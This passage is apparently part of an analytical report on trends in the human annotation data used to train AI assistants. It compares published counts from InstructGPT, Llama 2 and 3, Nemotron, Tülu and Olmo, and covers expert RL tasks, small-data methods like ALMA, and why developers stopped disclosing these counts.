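| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | "thousands", rewritten or checked | none for helpfulness | unclear for safety | partial |
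| Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 | 2025 | missing | missing | unknown | missing |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | missing | at most 40,476 commissioned | a compared pair | upper limit |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | missing | "minimal" | unknown | missing |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | October 2026 | missing | missing | unknown | missing |

### From InstructGPT to Llama 2

InstructGPT and Llama 2 are the best pair to compare because OpenAI and Meta both hired annotators to produce demonstrations and preference data, and published exact totals. Demonstrations roughly doubled, from 12,725 for InstructGPT to 27,540 for Llama 2. The growth in preference data depends on whether we count each InstructGPT ranking of K responses as one item, K − 1 successive picks, or K(K − 1)/2 pairs.

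| How to count InstructGPT's rankings | InstructGPT's total | Growth to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked prompts, training only | 33,207 | 42.7 times |
| Ranked prompts, with validation | 51,094 | 27.8 times |
| Successive picks, training only | 99,621 to 265,656 | 5.3 to 14.2 times |
| Pairs, training only | 199,242 to 1,195,452 | 1.2 to 7.1 times |
| Pairs, with validation | 306,564 to 1,839,384 | 0.8 to 4.6 times |

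Counted in pairs, Meta's dataset is between 1.2 and 7.1 times as large as OpenAI's older one, or about 4.3 times as large if OpenAI's annotators ranked five responses on average. The ratio of the published figures is 42.7, but that compares Meta's pairs with OpenAI's prompts. If we include validation data and assume that every ranking had nine responses, OpenAI's dataset would have more pairs than Meta's. That assumption is very unlikely to be true, since OpenAI's description suggests around ten pairs per prompt.

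The number of picks is probably closest to the number of decisions people made, but it doesn't measure how long each decision took or how much text the annotators read.

Specialists make mistakes with these units too. Lambert's 2023 post on Llama 2 includes a correction from the day after the model's release. His first estimate of the preference data's cost was off by a factor of two because he had counted prompts instead of comparisons.

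### Llama 3 and Nemotron-4

Llama 2 used 1,445,631 human annotations, and Nemotron-4 340B used about 20,000, or 1.4% as many. The drop is smaller if we count individual decisions. HelpSteer2's annotators gave at least 320,430 scores, 23% of the number of choices annotators made for Llama 2.

By the published figures, Meta's Llama 3 used at least 500 times as many human-annotated examples as Nemotron-4, which NVIDIA released two months later. Annotation practice across the industry can't have changed that much in two months, so the difference mostly reflects the two companies' choices. NVIDIA considered human data slow and expensive to collect, and it wanted to show that its models could generate training data for other developers.

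The Llama 3 figure is also uncertain. In a December 2024 paper, researchers at Meta's AI laboratory put it at "millions of human annotations", which could mean three million or ten million. They cite *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which gives no total.

Comparing reports from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies, but the results still conflict. Meta's count appears to have risen from Llama 2 to Llama 3, and the number of pairs NVIDIA commissioned rose almost fourfold from HelpSteer2 to HelpSteer3-Preference. But Ai2's count of human-written SFT examples, excluding the Aya dataset, fell from Tülu 1 to Olmo 3 Instruct.

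### Did growth continue unreported?

Developers may have kept buying more human data after they stopped publishing totals. If so, we would expect their reports to mention annotators without counting their work, and data suppliers to have more business than before.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of human comparisons but gives no total, and NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3.5 Super mentions new preference data without saying how much. On the supply side, the blogger andersonbcdefg argues in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that human-data providers are "bigger than ever" despite all the synthetic data. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk apparently from mid-2026, he reports 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter alone.

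We can't convert those hours into annotations without knowing what the experts did. They would produce 15 million comparisons at WebGPT's pace of 10 minutes each, or 250,000 tasks at ten hours each, a figure Foody uses in an example about pricing.

Mercor's hours do suggest that published counts leave out a lot of human work. Even at WebGPT's slow pace, all of Llama 2's comparisons would have taken about 236,000 hours, less than a tenth of Mercor's total for the quarter. But Mercor's hours cover many customers, some of the work goes into tests rather than training, and Foody has a commercial interest in making demand look strong.

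Human data did not grow everywhere, since Ai2 collected no human preferences for Tülu 3, one of the fully open recipes. These recipes are little evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, where a missing count is consistent with either growth or decline in the use of human data. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending $1 billion a year on reinforcement learning environments, but reported budgets are a different kind of evidence from annotation counts.

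### Did models replace annotators?

If models took over writing and judging training data, counts of human annotations should fall while datasets grow, and models trained with few new human labels should perform about as well as those trained with many. Nemotron-4, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 fit the first prediction. DeepSeek makes the strongest recent case for replacement in its 2026 report on V4, where it says the model's training method needs only a minimal set of human annotations.

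Lambert (2026) writes that many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models because collecting human preferences is complicated and expensive. But he adds that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. AI can also replace only part of the human work. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes people and AI curating preference data together.

NVIDIA's later work doesn't fit full replacement. It released HelpSteer3-Preference nine months after Nemotron-4, and it was still collecting preferences in 2026.

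Foody's explanation in the Sequoia Capital talk is that a model can't reliably identify its own mistakes. He estimates that a developer's best model might get half the grading criteria wrong if asked to write them for its own failures. A weaker model can still learn from tasks that a stronger one writes, but a developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to learn from. Foody sells human data, so his estimate needs independent support, but the argument fits the open recipes. Ai2 used GPT-4o to judge responses for Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1 to write them for Olmo 3 Think.

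### Did developers switch to fewer, harder tasks?

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue in *Sweatshop data is over* that annotation work has changed. They write that simple labeling by large numbers of low-paid workers was enough to teach early models the basics, but that current models have already mastered them. If they are right, we'd expect fewer quick judgments, more tasks from experts, and more hours per item.

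Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell such tasks, including Mechanize, the three authors' own company. Foody describes the same change and dates it to around 2024. The technology journalist Kantrowitz (2026) quotes a Scale AI manager as saying that more than half of the company's training work involves reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain gathered accounts for the research organization Epoch AI from 18 people at startups and AI laboratories in early 2026. They report that Mercor, Surge and other companies that used to sell mainly human-labeled data now also sell reinforcement learning environments. *Is 'Sweatshop Data' Really Over?* (Perrigo, 2025) disputes the claim that low-paid data work is disappearing.

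Published reports support the claim about harder work. NVIDIA hired people with relevant degrees for HelpSteer3-Preference, and Surge's experts wrote rubrics for Meta. The reports also describe many quick judgments. Meta's annotators marked individual rubric criteria as met or not met, perhaps 144,000 times.

There is much less support for "fewer". Foody says that some leading laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. A laboratory that bought at that rate for a year would get 600,000 tasks from one supplier, equal to 42% of the number of comparisons Llama 2 had. However, Foody's figure is hard to reconcile with Mercor's hours. At ten hours each, 50,000 tasks a month would take 1.5 million hours a quarter, so two such customers would need more than Mercor's reported total. Either most tasks take less than ten hours or very few customers buy at that rate.

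A count of tasks would also have problems of its own:

- One simulated spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one. Barber and Denain found that people in the industry don't use "environment" and "task" consistently.
- Suppliers sell some tasks to several laboratories, so adding up the laboratories' purchases would count the same work more than once.
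- A buyer can use a task for reinforcement learning or testing, or turn successful attempts at it into SFT examples.

Models also do some of the work of making tasks. According to *What working at Mechanize is like*, the company's staff spend most of their time directing coding agents, which write the features and tests. For one of Mercor's legal environments, lawyers outlined a case and listed the messages and files it should contain, and models helped write them. A "human-made" task may therefore contain much more text from models than from people.

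The changes could also happen together. A laboratory could replace a million comparisons with 100,000 expert tasks and use a model to judge everything else. Its count of human-annotated items would fall by 90%, but its hours of human work could rise.

### How little human data is enough?

In an early test of how well a small amount of human data can work, published in 2023, Meta researchers trained a model called LIMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples and no preference data. It gave good answers to a wide range of requests. Meta also used a small set of demonstrations for Llama 2, but it still bought 1.4 million comparisons. So evidence that a small dataset can work doesn't show that developers buy small ones.

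Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024), in *ALMA*, extended the idea to preference training. They started with the smallest Llama 3 base model, 5,000 example responses and 4,000 human ratings. The ratings came from people who scored two responses to each of 2,000 prompts from 0 to 10. The method worked as follows:

1. The base model wrote 100 million different prompts, imitating a few of the seed prompts each time. The team sorted them into a million groups and drew each round's 50,000 prompts from different groups, so that common requests wouldn't dominate.
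2. Several versions of the model wrote a total of 200 responses to each prompt.
3. A judge model, trained on the human ratings, scored the responses, and the team kept the best one.
4. The team retrained the base model on the seed examples and all the responses it had kept so far. It then started another round with new prompts.

To use the judge's uncertainty, the team calculated each score as Σ k·p(k), where p(k) is the probability that the judge gives to score k, instead of taking a single whole number. This made the judge better at telling good responses apart and raised its accuracy on a standard test of judges from 66.9% to 84.6%. Over ten rounds, the judge scored about 100 million responses, or 25,000 for every human rating.

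The table gives average scores out of 10 from two automatic graders, GPT-4o and a reward model called Armo.

| Model | GPT-4o | Armo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base model, shown three examples | 4.00 | 3.95 |
| After SFT on the 5,000 seed examples | 7.94 | 7.78 |
| After ten more rounds | 8.22 | 8.34 |
| Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8.25 | 8.41 |

The final model almost matches Meta's, but the benchmarks may be too easy to reveal a difference between them. By GPT-4o's scores, the 5,000 seed examples alone closed 93% of the gap between the base model and Meta's assistant. The five tests contain only 1,730 prompts, and models did all the grading. The team also used Armo's scores to choose its methods, which could inflate the final Armo score. Yasunaga and colleagues don't claim to match Meta's model on every kind of task, and they leave safety for future work.

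Of the team's 9,000 labeled examples, only the 4,000 ratings were new human work. The other 5,000 were seed examples from Daring-Anteater, the SFT dataset that Wang and colleagues used alongside HelpSteer2. Models wrote most of the responses in that dataset, and the team's figure leaves out the human data those models had learned from. The method also needed 512 high-end processors for about five days, so computation replaced some of the annotation.

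In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) compared ways to choose which pairs of responses people should judge. Developers often choose at random. The best method paired responses with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and favored the pairs likely to be most informative. It significantly outperformed the alternatives when the number of judgments was limited. A smaller dataset might therefore contain as much information as a larger one, although the study doesn't establish the minimum number of judgments needed to train an assistant.

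Foody told Sequoia Capital's audience that a model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6% after training on 1,800 expert tasks. The tasks and the test both came from Mercor. Foody gave no results for smaller or larger sets, so we can't tell whether 180 tasks would have produced most of the gain.

A better experiment would train the same model on increasing amounts of human data, as Meta did with Llama 2's reward models. Their accuracy was still rising when the data ran out. The two results are compatible, because a few thousand annotations can be enough to match an existing assistant on chat benchmarks while a million more still help to build a better one.

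### Who publishes counts

The developers that publish counts aren't a representative sample. Ai2 releases its data as part of its mission. NVIDIA and DeepSeek present needing little human annotation as a strength of their methods, so they have a reason to mention how little they used. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are probably among the largest buyers of human annotations, no longer publish counts for their assistants.

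Buyers and sellers have several reasons not to disclose details. Barber and Denain describe the market for environments as "largely behind closed doors", and some laboratories build tasks themselves partly to keep their training priorities secret. Mercor sets up separate teams for its most important customers so that their data stays exclusive. Lambert notes that default contract terms often forbid buyers from releasing the data. Such terms could stop a developer from publishing its dataset, but not necessarily from publishing a count.

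Companies disclosed less as competition grew. OpenAI published exact figures for InstructGPT in 2022, but in March 2023 it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details of how it built GPT-4's training data. That July, Lambert thought research sharing was at "an all-time low" and praised Llama 2 as an exception. In April 2024, Meta described Llama 3's human data in half a sentence. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open models are, said the Llama 3 model card provided "the absolute minimum of detail". By July 2024 Meta had also stopped publishing a total for its human data, and it hasn't made clear why.

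The average published count can fall while data volume grows, if the developers that use the most annotations stop publishing their counts. Suppose four developers use 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 and 1 million annotations, and all publish their counts. The average is 290,000. Two years later, each uses twice as many, but the two that use the most no longer publish. The average published count has fallen by 79%, to 60,000.

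A trend line through the real counts would be just as misleading, because the forecast depends on which model supplies the second point. At a constant rate of growth, a line from Meta's Llama 2 through its Llama 3 reaches nearly 10 billion human annotations per model by December 2026. A line from Llama 2 through NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 reaches less than one annotation by the same date.
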